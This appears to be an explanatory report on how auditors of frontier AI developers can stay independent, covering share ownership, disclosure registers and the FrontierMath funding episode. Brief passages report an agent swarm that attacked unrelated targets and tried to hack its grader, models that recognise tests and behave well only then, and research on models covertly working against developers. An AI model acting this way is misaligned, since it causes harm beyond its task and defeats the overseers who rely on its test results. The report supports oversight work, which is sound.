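# Conflict-of-interest safeguards for auditors of frontier AI developers

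## What does independence mean for an auditor of frontier AI?

In a frontier AI audit, people outside the company check whether a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is as safe and secure as it claims. These developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take, but outsiders cannot confirm most of it because the evidence is in training records, internal test results and the knowledge of staff. Some of that evidence should stay confidential, since a full account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them. Other industries handle this kind of problem by letting an auditor examine the confidential material and report a conclusion to the public. This is useful only if the public has good reason to believe the auditor.

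### Audits and evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether the developer's claims are true, such as a claim that a safeguard blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. The comparison with standards catches problems that the developer's claims don't cover.

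A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Researchers put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and study its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, others for bad behaviour such as lying. Evaluations can form part of an audit but cannot replace one, because drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part is what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error. A model may pass every test even though the company protects it poorly against theft or runs a more capable version in-house that no outsider has seen. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise a test and behave well during it, which makes evidence from inside the company more valuable.

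SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It had four business days with the model, one fewer than agreed; under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. In October 2026 SecureBio was also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That review is much closer to an audit, because SecureBio was judging the developer's own reasoning.

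The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose and treats auditing as a separate, broader subject. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. An assessor may also investigate the same question using their own methods. Or the developer may only need expertise and extra staff, and ask the assessor to design a test in a specialised field. Confirmation and independent testing both belong in an audit, but designing tests for the developer does not, and an assessor who has done so is badly placed to judge those tests later.

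How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best current practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Some developers have widened access since then, but auditors still have to take much of what the company tells them on trust.

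### Who does the work

Few organisations can audit frontier AI developers, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. The most prominent is California-based METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). By mid-October, six of its staff were working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research studies, among other things, whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs an industry group for evaluators.

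Commercial firms have moved quickly into embedded evaluation. Anthropic picked the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. In November, OpenAI signed up its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining models' internal workings. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were good picks but that the terms fell well short of what OpenAI had promised.

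Accounting firms approach AI auditing through management systems. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Schellman Compliance, a sister company of an accounting firm, issued the certificate. Such a certificate attests that a company has processes for handling risk, but it is little evidence of whether a given model is dangerous.

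Governments also have testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary program under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Public bodies do not depend on developers' fees, but they answer to politicians, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

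### Autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, hardly anyone outside the field cared how independent AI auditors were. Then, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and committed his company to admitting outside evaluators on terms similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

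The White House took up the idea at the end of the month. On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor who assesses them;
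- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), but it has no legal weight. The signatories set no penalties and left open who would choose the auditors and what standards would apply, a gap noted in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On December 3 the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois and California have passed their own AI audit laws, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have picked their own reviewers.

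### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when only the evidence and professional judgment shape the conclusion. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the ethics code that the profession follows in much of the world, calls this independence of mind. An auditor is independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant facts would find no tie serious enough to suspect bias.

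Auditors need to appear independent as well as be independent, because nobody can inspect whether an auditor is actually unbiased. Bias leaves few traces in an audit report, especially when the evidence behind the report is secret, so outsiders have to judge by the ties they can see. An audit that outsiders don't believe has failed, even if everything in it is correct.

METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, among them the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Eastland reported that officials in the Trump administration had a different suspicion about safety reviewers in general. They suspected that many have links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters tend to favour slowing AI down. So some sceptics fear that evaluators are too close to a developer,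 and others that they are too hostile to AI development. None of this shows that METR has ever slanted a finding. The accountants' test helps somewhat, because it depends on what a reasonable and informed person would conclude, not on what a political opponent alleges. It is less useful for deciding which friendships and shared convictions should count in a field so small that most of the qualified people know each other.

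Having no ties to a developer is not enough, because an auditor of frontier AI also needs access, and getting it creates a tie. An academic who has never dealt with a developer is independent but can audit almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rest on public information, and that developers who grant deeper access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Through those contracts, the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

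### Five threats

The ethics board's code defines independence and gives accountants a procedure for protecting it. They look for threats to their independence and judge whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find each one acceptable. If not, they must remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or decline the work. The code sorts threats into five kinds, all of which have counterparts in frontier AI.

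A self-interest threat arises when the auditor stands to gain or lose from the audit's findings. The most obvious example is owning shares in the developer. METR has disclosed a subtler one. It works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses, and it acknowledges that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported.

Self-review means judging work that one helped to produce. Suppose a developer short of biologists hires an evaluator to design its test for bioweapons knowledge, and a year later hires the same evaluator to audit the risk report that relies on the test. The evaluator would have to admit its own mistake to call the test flawed. The risk is real, since the Frontier Model Forum lists supplying expertise to developers among the normal functions of outside assessors.

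Familiarity weakens an auditor's independence slowly. An auditor who works beside the same people for long enough comes to like them, absorb their assumptions and accept explanations that a stranger would question. This could happen to the team of six that Apollo Research is placing within OpenAI for four months, even if nobody behaves badly.

An advocacy threat exists when the auditor promotes the client's interests to others. NPR found that Accenture already had an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools, and neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release about the evaluation work. A finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe would be awkward for the Accenture staff who recommend them to customers. Because Accenture has money at stake in those recommendations, the relationship also creates a self-interest threat.

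Intimidation covers any pressure, real or perceived, that deters an auditor from being objective, even if nobody makes an explicit threat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the state's new auditor laws, has heard evaluators say "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The people an auditor needs to hear from can also face pressure. Two of three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

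### Four borrowed tools

Brundage and colleagues propose four safeguards based on how other industries keep auditors honest. The first is mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditor and developer. The second is standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for the auditor with the easiest conditions. The third is cooling-off periods, which require people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, to wait a set time before taking on certain work. The fourth is paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues are more tentative about payment, and call for urgent exploration of the options.

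The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, though not every author endorses every claim. Organisations like these would gain from compulsory audits, so the paper's case for more auditing calls for some caution. The same concern doesn't apply to the restrictions on payment and job moves, which would burden auditors.

Set against the accountants' five threats, the tools cover the ground unevenly.

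| Tool | Threats it addresses | Threats it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial relationships | Self-interest and paid advocacy, by exposing them to outsiders; the interest itself remains | Familiarity, intimidation, most self-review |
| Standard terms of engagement | Intimidation, where the developer could otherwise threaten to find a more pliable auditor | Self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy |
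| Cooling-off periods in both directions | Familiarity with recent colleagues; self-review by former staff; self-interest of auditors hoping for a job at the developer | Advocacy, intimidation, the firm's own interest in fees |
| Alternative payment models | Self-interest in audit fees; intimidation by threatening to withhold them | Self-review, familiarity, advocacy, intimidation by threatening to withhold access |

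The four tools protect least against advocacy, and not much better against self-review. A cooling-off period keeps a former employee away from her old work, but none of the tools stops an auditing firm from selling the developer other services or selling the developer's products to others. Disclosure would only reveal this business. The researchers who signed the September letter were stricter about such business. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, not to be owned by them, and not to receive any payment that depends on the findings.

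An auditor's independence also depends on access. Even if someone else pays the auditor, only the developer can open its systems, so an auditor who fears losing access next year has a reason to be lenient this year. Standard terms would help if they fixed access in advance and developers had to accept them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal mandate covering both the evaluations and how extensive they must be.

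## Which financial interests should disqualify an auditor?

An auditor who owns shares in the company she audits will lose money if her report makes the share price fall. US rules have long banned financial auditors from nearly all such holdings. A similar ban is harder to apply in frontier AI because many people with the right skills earned shares or options in earlier jobs at developers, and some cannot sell them yet.

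### The rule for financial auditors

Auditors of US listed companies must follow Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. The rule opens with a general test much like the one in the accountants' ethics code, with a reasonable investor as the informed outsider. It then lists disqualifying ties. An accountant is not independent if she has a direct financial interest in the client, or a material indirect one, at any time during the engagement or the period that the audited accounts cover (SEC, 2021).

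A direct interest of any size disqualifies an auditor, even a single share, bond or option. An indirect interest, such as a stake held through a fund, disqualifies only if it is material. The rule sets no threshold for materiality, though accountants often use 5% of a household's net worth. An interest held through a fund or private company still counts as direct if the auditor has a say in what it buys, or if it is not diversified and has at least 20% of its money in the client.

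The ban applies to the accounting firm itself, including its pension plan, and to people whom the SEC calls covered persons:

- everyone on the audit team, including colleagues whom the team consults on technical questions;
- everyone who supervises the audit, checks its quality or helps set the lead partner's pay, up to the firm's chief executive;
- partners and managers who have provided the client with ten or more hours of other services;
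- all other partners in the lead partner's office.

Their spouses and dependants face the same ban. Parents, siblings and adult children may own shares in the client, provided they don't control it or hold more than 5%. An employee in another city who has nothing to do with the audit may also own shares, within similar limits. The ban therefore doesn't apply to most people at a firm with tens of thousands of staff, but it would apply to nearly everyone at an evaluator with thirty people in one office, because colleagues there consult each other all the time.

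The exceptions mostly concern timing. A firm that takes on a new client can get rid of forbidden holdings before it signs the engagement letter or starts work. Someone who inherits shares has up to 30 days to sell them once she knows about them and is free to sell. A similar 30-day limit covers shares that a spouse receives from an employer, but only if the covered person neither works on the audit nor supervises it. The SEC therefore already accepts that some people own shares they can't sell, but it makes no such allowance for shares that a member of the audit team earned in an old job.

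An auditor is also not independent under the SEC's rule if the client has invested in the auditing firm. Under that rule, a young evaluation company that raised capital by selling shares to a developer could not audit that developer.

### Who can sell, and when

OpenAI is still a private company. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). By September, Sam Altman had pushed the listing back to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

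Until then, former staff depend largely on sales that OpenAI arranges. In the latest, OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion in shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Earlier rounds came to $6.6 billion and $1.5 billion. The company decides when a round happens, so a former employee who wants to become independent of OpenAI needs its cooperation.

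Until recently, Anthropic's shareholders also needed the company's approval to sell, as the share-trading platform Forge Global warned buyers. On November 19, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 a share. Most holders agreed not to sell their shares for 180 days, and the co-founders for 365 days, under agreements called lock-ups, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*.

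The lock-up ends in stages. Non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price, according to the prospectus as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must use a trading plan that fixes the amount, price and date of each sale in advance, at least 60 days ahead for many of them. The 180-day lock-up ends around mid-May 2027.

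SpaceX, the parent of Musk's AI business, went public in June. Most of its earlier shareholders can sell in stages, while Musk must wait 366 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have traded publicly for years, so their former staff can normally sell vested shares at any time.

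Some people keep shares they could sell. When Anthropic arranged a sale earlier in 2026, buyers got fewer shares than planned because current and former employees wanted to keep theirs until the listing (Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*). A rule for auditors has to excuse those who hold shares they cannot sell, but not those who are waiting for a higher price.

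### Stakes held through funds and other companies

Almost anyone with a pension or savings fund has some money in AI developers. A $100,000 investment in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, includes about $9,190 in Alphabet, $8,950 in Microsoft, $7,220 in Amazon, $4,860 in SpaceX and $4,140 in Meta, based on the weights in Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). These companies, which build frontier models or own large stakes in firms that do, make up about a third of the fund. Anthropic joins the index on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. More than $800 billion follows the index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

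These interests are small. If an audit of Google lowered Alphabet's share price by 5%, the owner of that $100,000 fund holding would lose about $460. The SEC's rule exempts anyone who owns 5% or less of a diversified fund, which covers nearly every private saver. A Nasdaq-100 fund may be too concentrated to count as diversified, since five companies make up almost half of it. But no developer makes up close to 20% of the fund, the level at which the SEC would treat the holding as direct, so the holding would disqualify an auditor only if it were material to her. An AI rule could simply exempt broad index funds.

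It is harder to decide whether shares in one of the client's large investors should disqualify an auditor. Someone who owns Alphabet stock plainly can't audit Google, but she might be able to audit Anthropic. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 11%, stakes worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The SEC's rule disqualifies an auditor who owns shares in an investor if the investor's stake in the client is material to the investor and the investor can exercise significant influence over the client. Alphabet and Amazon hold only non-voting shares, which suggests limited influence, but Anthropic relies on both for computing power, and such dependence can give an investor influence without votes.

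Microsoft's shareholders have a clearer conflict over OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, before later funding rounds, and has accounted for it as a business over which it has significant influence. NDTV Profit reported that Microsoft also bought shares in Anthropic in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

A simpler AI rule would name these investors and bar auditors from owning their shares directly. The burden would be light, because an auditor can sell listed shares in Microsoft or Amazon in a day and put the money in a broad fund.

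The SEC's list covers interests in the client but has no specific ban on shares in the client's competitors. This gap matters more in AI than in accounting, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and customers who lose faith in one may move to another. An auditor of OpenAI with a large holding in Anthropic could gain from a harsh report, or lose if the report frightened investors away from AI altogether. Outsiders can't know which effect she expects, so she should at least have to disclose the holding, and a lead auditor should probably sell it.

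### How strict should the ban be?

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts, and that everyone else on the audit disclose whatever equity they hold. They propose this compromise because so many experts hold shares in developers that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The paper is not quite consistent, since one sentence would bar individual auditors generally from holding a direct stake, while a later sentence and a footnote apply the ban only to leads. It leaves detailed standards for difficult cases to later work. Illinois has written a ban on financial interests into its audit law.

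One argument for a stricter rule is that even the appearance of a conflict can damage trust in an audit. When the SEC adopted its modern auditor independence rules in 2000, it cited testimony from John Whitehead, a retired chairman of Goldman Sachs, that markets suffer if the integrity of financial statements "in any way falls under suspicion". Suspicion about an AI auditor is harder to dispel, because the public has much less to check the audit against than investors do, who can compare a company's accounts with its later results.

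Owning shares in a developer works much like a contingent fee for an auditor, and hardly anyone defends contingent fees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, wants evaluators to refuse payments or other rewards from a developer that depend on the outcome. An auditor whose shares rise after a clean report receives a reward that depends on the outcome, even if nobody at the developer intended it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists equity among the ties that can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud.

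A ban that covers only lead auditors may also miss the people whose judgment matters most. A lead might know little about how to test a monitoring system and rely entirely on a specialist who does. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest that leads sign the findings. Signing gives the lead a reason to be careful, but the lead might still not know enough to notice that a specialist's judgment is biased.

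Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the expertise. They put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. Their argument covers ties of every kind, but it is weaker for shares than for past employment, because most people can eventually sell their shares but nobody can undo having worked for a developer.

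The better argument for leniency is that a strict ban is expensive for the people it affects. An engineer with a few million dollars of shares in a fast-growing developer would have to sell them, pay tax and give up future gains to take a job that probably pays less. Some would refuse, and those with the most recent inside knowledge also tend to have the most shares. Anyone who can't sell their shares would be excluded even if they wanted the job.

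The difficulty of selling shares in private companies, which Brundage and colleagues cited in January 2026, is shrinking. Anthropic and SpaceX have since listed, and OpenAI may follow next year. A temporary allowance now makes more sense than a permanent exemption for everyone below the lead. Auditors who are free to sell their shares should do so before joining the audit, and those who aren't should stay out of the lead role and commit in advance to selling at the first opportunity.

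### Selling, trusts and recusal

Selling the shares removes the interest completely, but the auditor has to do it early. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, an auditor who has seen confidential test results may be breaking insider-trading law if she sells. An auditor whose shares are still in a lock-up should therefore set up a fixed trading plan before she gets access, so that the shares are sold on schedule whatever she learns. If the developer is private, it would have to let her sell through a buyback. Contracts can settle all of this if the developer agrees, but forcing an unwilling developer to buy back shares or waive a lock-up would take legislation.

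**A certificate of divestiture** would make selling cheaper. US government officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can ask for one before the sale. The Office of Government Ethics issues it to officials in the executive branch. An official who puts the proceeds into US government bonds or approved diversified funds within 60 days pays no capital gains tax until she sells those, so the whole sum stays invested in the meantime.

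Private auditors can't get these certificates, and Congress would have to amend section 1043 of the tax code to include them. A former OpenAI researcher who joins the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a regular employee could qualify, but one who joins METR to do similar work could not. An amendment may be hard to pass because it would cost the Treasury some revenue and benefit people who are already wealthy. It would still be a cheap way to remove one of the main reasons for refusing to sell.

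In a **blind trust**, an independent trustee manages an auditor's investments without telling her what she owns. Private individuals can set one up under existing law. It works poorly for employee shares, because she knows the trust holds them until the trustee sells them. If the shares can't be sold, the trust may hold little else for years. Under the SEC's 20% test, a trust made up mainly of one developer's stock would still give her a direct interest in that developer. Blind trusts are more useful for an ordinary mixed portfolio, where the aim is to stop an auditor from choosing investments based on what she learns at work.

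**Recusal** means staying out of decisions that affect one's own holdings. An evaluator can require it through staff policy or contracts, without a change in the law. It suits an organisation large enough to assign the shareholder to a different developer, though the shareholder may still have an interest in the results of a rival's audit. It doesn't suit an evaluator's chief executive, who supervises every audit and decides on pay, or a lead auditor, whose conclusion about the company as a whole is likely to affect the share price.

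### A hypothetical former employee

*This example and its figures are hypothetical.* A researcher left a private developer last year with 10,000 vested shares, worth $4 million at the company's last buyback price of $400 each. She can't sell them until the next buyback, in twelve months. She now works for an evaluator that is about to start a six-month audit of the developer. If a critical report cut the value of her shares by 5%, she would lose $200,000, which is as much as she earns in a year.

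| Rule | Her part in this audit | Her $200,000 at stake | What readers of the report learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | None | Cannot influence the findings through her work | Nothing about her shares, since she had no part |
| Ban on lead auditors only | Can design and run tests, but not sign the conclusions | Could influence her own tests | A member of the team holds shares |
| Disclosure alone | Can lead the audit and sign it | Could influence the whole audit | The lead auditor holds shares |

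Under the full ban, the evaluator can't use her on this audit but could use her on the next one. In the buyback, she sells her shares for $4 million, a gain of $3.6 million. At an assumed tax rate of 30%, she owes $1.08 million and has $2.92 million left to invest. With a certificate of divestiture, she could reinvest the full $4 million and pay the tax later.

Barring a shareholder only from leading the audit is tolerable if a colleague without shares can repeat her most important tests. If she is the only person at the evaluator who understands how the developer trains its models, a colleague's signature adds little assurance. Disclosure alone is the weakest option. A reader who learns that the lead auditor has $4 million invested in the developer knows to be suspicious but cannot tell which findings to discount.

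The developer could offer to buy her out early. That would end the conflict over the shares, but the developer would have paid her $4 million as a favour just before she audited it. It would be cleaner to give any former employee who joins an auditor a standing right to sell their shares at the last buyback price, on terms the developer had fixed before it knew who would use them.

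## What should auditors disclose, and do public registers work?

Auditors who own shares in a developer can sell them, which is much better than only disclosing them. When the conflict is a sister who works at the developer or an old friendship, the choice is usually between disclosing the tie and taking the auditor off the job. How well disclosure works then depends largely on whom the auditor tells and when.

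### Telling the client, the reader or everyone

Auditors of US listed companies must tell the client's audit committee in writing, at least once a year, about every relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. The committee, which is made up of outside directors, can then choose another firm. But the public doesn't see these disclosures, and an AI developer usually already knows about its auditor's ties to it, often because the developer created them.

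A disclosure statement in the audit report reaches the people who rely on the audit. But it appears after the work is finished, covers one engagement, and leaves out any auditor whose work the developer stopped before publication.

A conflict register is a public, regularly updated record of the ties between auditors and the companies they audit. It can list a contract the week the parties sign it, and it lets outsiders compare auditors or follow one person across several employers. It is also the most intrusive option.

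Other fields already run registers, and each records something different.

| Register | Who files | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB's Form AP, for US listed companies | The auditor, normally within 35 days of the audit report's filing with the SEC | The lead partner's name and a permanent ID number; other firms that did at least 5% of the hours | Financial and personal ties |
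| Audit fee disclosures in US company filings | The audited company, every year | Fees for audit, audit-related work, tax and everything else, over two years | The people involved |
| Open Payments, for US doctors | Drug and device makers | Each payment's recipient, amount, date, type and related product; stakes held by doctors and their immediate families | Friendships, professional loyalties |
| European Medicines Agency's list of experts | The expert, every year | Jobs, consulting, advisory roles, shares, patents and research funding linked to drug companies | Most social ties |
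| Declarations by the EU AI Act's scientific panel | The expert | Interests that bear on independence from AI providers | Private auditors outside the panel |

The European Medicines Agency sorts experts by whether they declare direct, indirect or no interests in drug companies, and restricts their work accordingly. An expert with a current conflict might answer a committee's questions but not vote. The AI Act's panel is the closest parallel to auditors of frontier AI developers, because the European Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate general-purpose models. The Act requires each member to make a public declaration and the Commission's AI Office to manage any conflicts. California's new registry mainly lists auditors and gives less information about their conflicts.

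Open Payments has the best design for catching omissions, because the companies that make the payments report them. Doctors get 45 days to check and dispute an entry before it goes online. In 2018, reporters at the *New York Times* and ProPublica used the database to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, had left company payments out of dozens of research articles. Drug and device makers had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million. He resigned within days. An AI register could allow similar checks by having the developer and the auditor file separately and publishing any mismatch.

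Naming the lead auditor is easy, but the evidence that it improves audits is mixed. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose in Britain after lead partners had to sign reports in their own names. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of an immediate change in quality after the United States began naming partners on Form AP in 2017. Partners may take more care when they sign a report than when they are named on a form, or American partners may already have been careful because they feared lawsuits.

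### What disclosure does to advisers

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers examined it up close and suggested a figure. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate. Some advisers were paid the same way, but others earned more when the guesses were higher, and only some of their guessers knew this.

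Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with an incentive to push guesses up suggested about $20 when the incentive was hidden and about $24 when the guesser knew about it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less and their advisers earned more than when the incentive was hidden.

There are two likely reasons. An adviser who expects her advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and an adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel freer to be biased. Either could affect an auditor. For example, she may feel that she has done her duty once she has mentioned that her husband works at the developer.

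Still, the advisers in that experiment were anonymous students who faced no penalty for bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009) ran a version that let recipients pay to punish the adviser, and found that disclosure combined with this threat made advice less biased. Auditors have reputations to lose, but in frontier AI an audit's errors may go undiscovered for years, or forever.

The advisers in the 2005 study also could not refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could refuse it. More of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Even voluntary disclosure had this effect, because advisers liked being able to say that they had no conflict. The strongest argument for a register is that an evaluator may decline a developer's consulting fee if she knows it will appear next to her name.

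Disclosure works best on ties that people can avoid, such as side contracts, gifts and shares they are free to sell. It helps least when the tie is something like a sibling's job at the developer, and in those cases it has to be combined with some action, such as moving the auditor to a different developer.

Who makes the disclosure matters too. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people who heard about a conflict from their own adviser trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was crooked. The pressure eased when the information came from someone else or when they could decide in private. A developer's directors could easily feel the same pressure, since they meet the auditor in person. They would do better to get the list of conflicts from a registrar before the meeting.

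### What happened when doctors' payments went public

Few patients look at Open Payments. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,542 American adults around its launch in 2014. Only 12% knew that information on industry payments to doctors was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received any. Of the respondents the researchers could match to a doctor, 65% had recently seen one who took industry money.

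Disclosure had a small effect on the payments themselves. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) compared doctors newly exposed to disclosure with doctors in states that already had it, and estimated that monthly payments fell by 2% on average, and by less among the doctors who had been getting the most. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that prescriptions in three classes of drugs fell after Massachusetts passed its own disclosure law, and they thought doctors were monitoring themselves rather than responding to patients. The law also restricted gifts, so disclosure may not account for the whole decline.

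Public disclosure was also associated with lower trust in doctors, including those who had taken no money, in a national panel that Kanter and colleagues (2019) surveyed before the launch and again two years later. People seem to have heard that doctors take money without looking up which ones do. An AI register could similarly lower trust in careful evaluators, especially if headlines report the number of ties but not how serious they are.

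A public register should work better in some ways for AI auditors than it does in medicine. Open Payments receives millions of records a year, while a register of frontier AI auditors might have a few dozen entries, which one journalist could read in an afternoon. Its likely users are reporters, regulators, insurers and rival evaluators, who have more reason to check it than a patient has to check Open Payments.

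### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research non-profit, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

Hardly anyone noticed OpenAI's involvement until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the web forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, called the lack of transparency a mistake. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and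 that Epoch was keeping a separate set for its own checks.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between this and the score announced in December doesn't show cheating, because the released version was a different model and ran with less computing power. But the episode damaged Epoch's credibility. People who had accepted a surprising result without question now had to ask what else they hadn't been told, and some contributors said they might not have taken part had they known.

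An audit contract could contain the same clause as the contract for FrontierMath, which was a benchmark. Disclosing the conflict to the client would have achieved nothing here, because the client was its source. The acknowledgement appeared in the paper after the benchmark had been gaining a reputation for six weeks. A register would have helped only if Epoch had been free to file an entry, so a rule on registers must be paired with one that bars auditors from signing contracts that hide who is paying.

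### What evaluators publish now

Evaluators' reports have become fairly open about the developer's control over the text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) states that METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement and that Anthropic could redact or veto the review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. The review does not mention staff shareholdings or personal ties.

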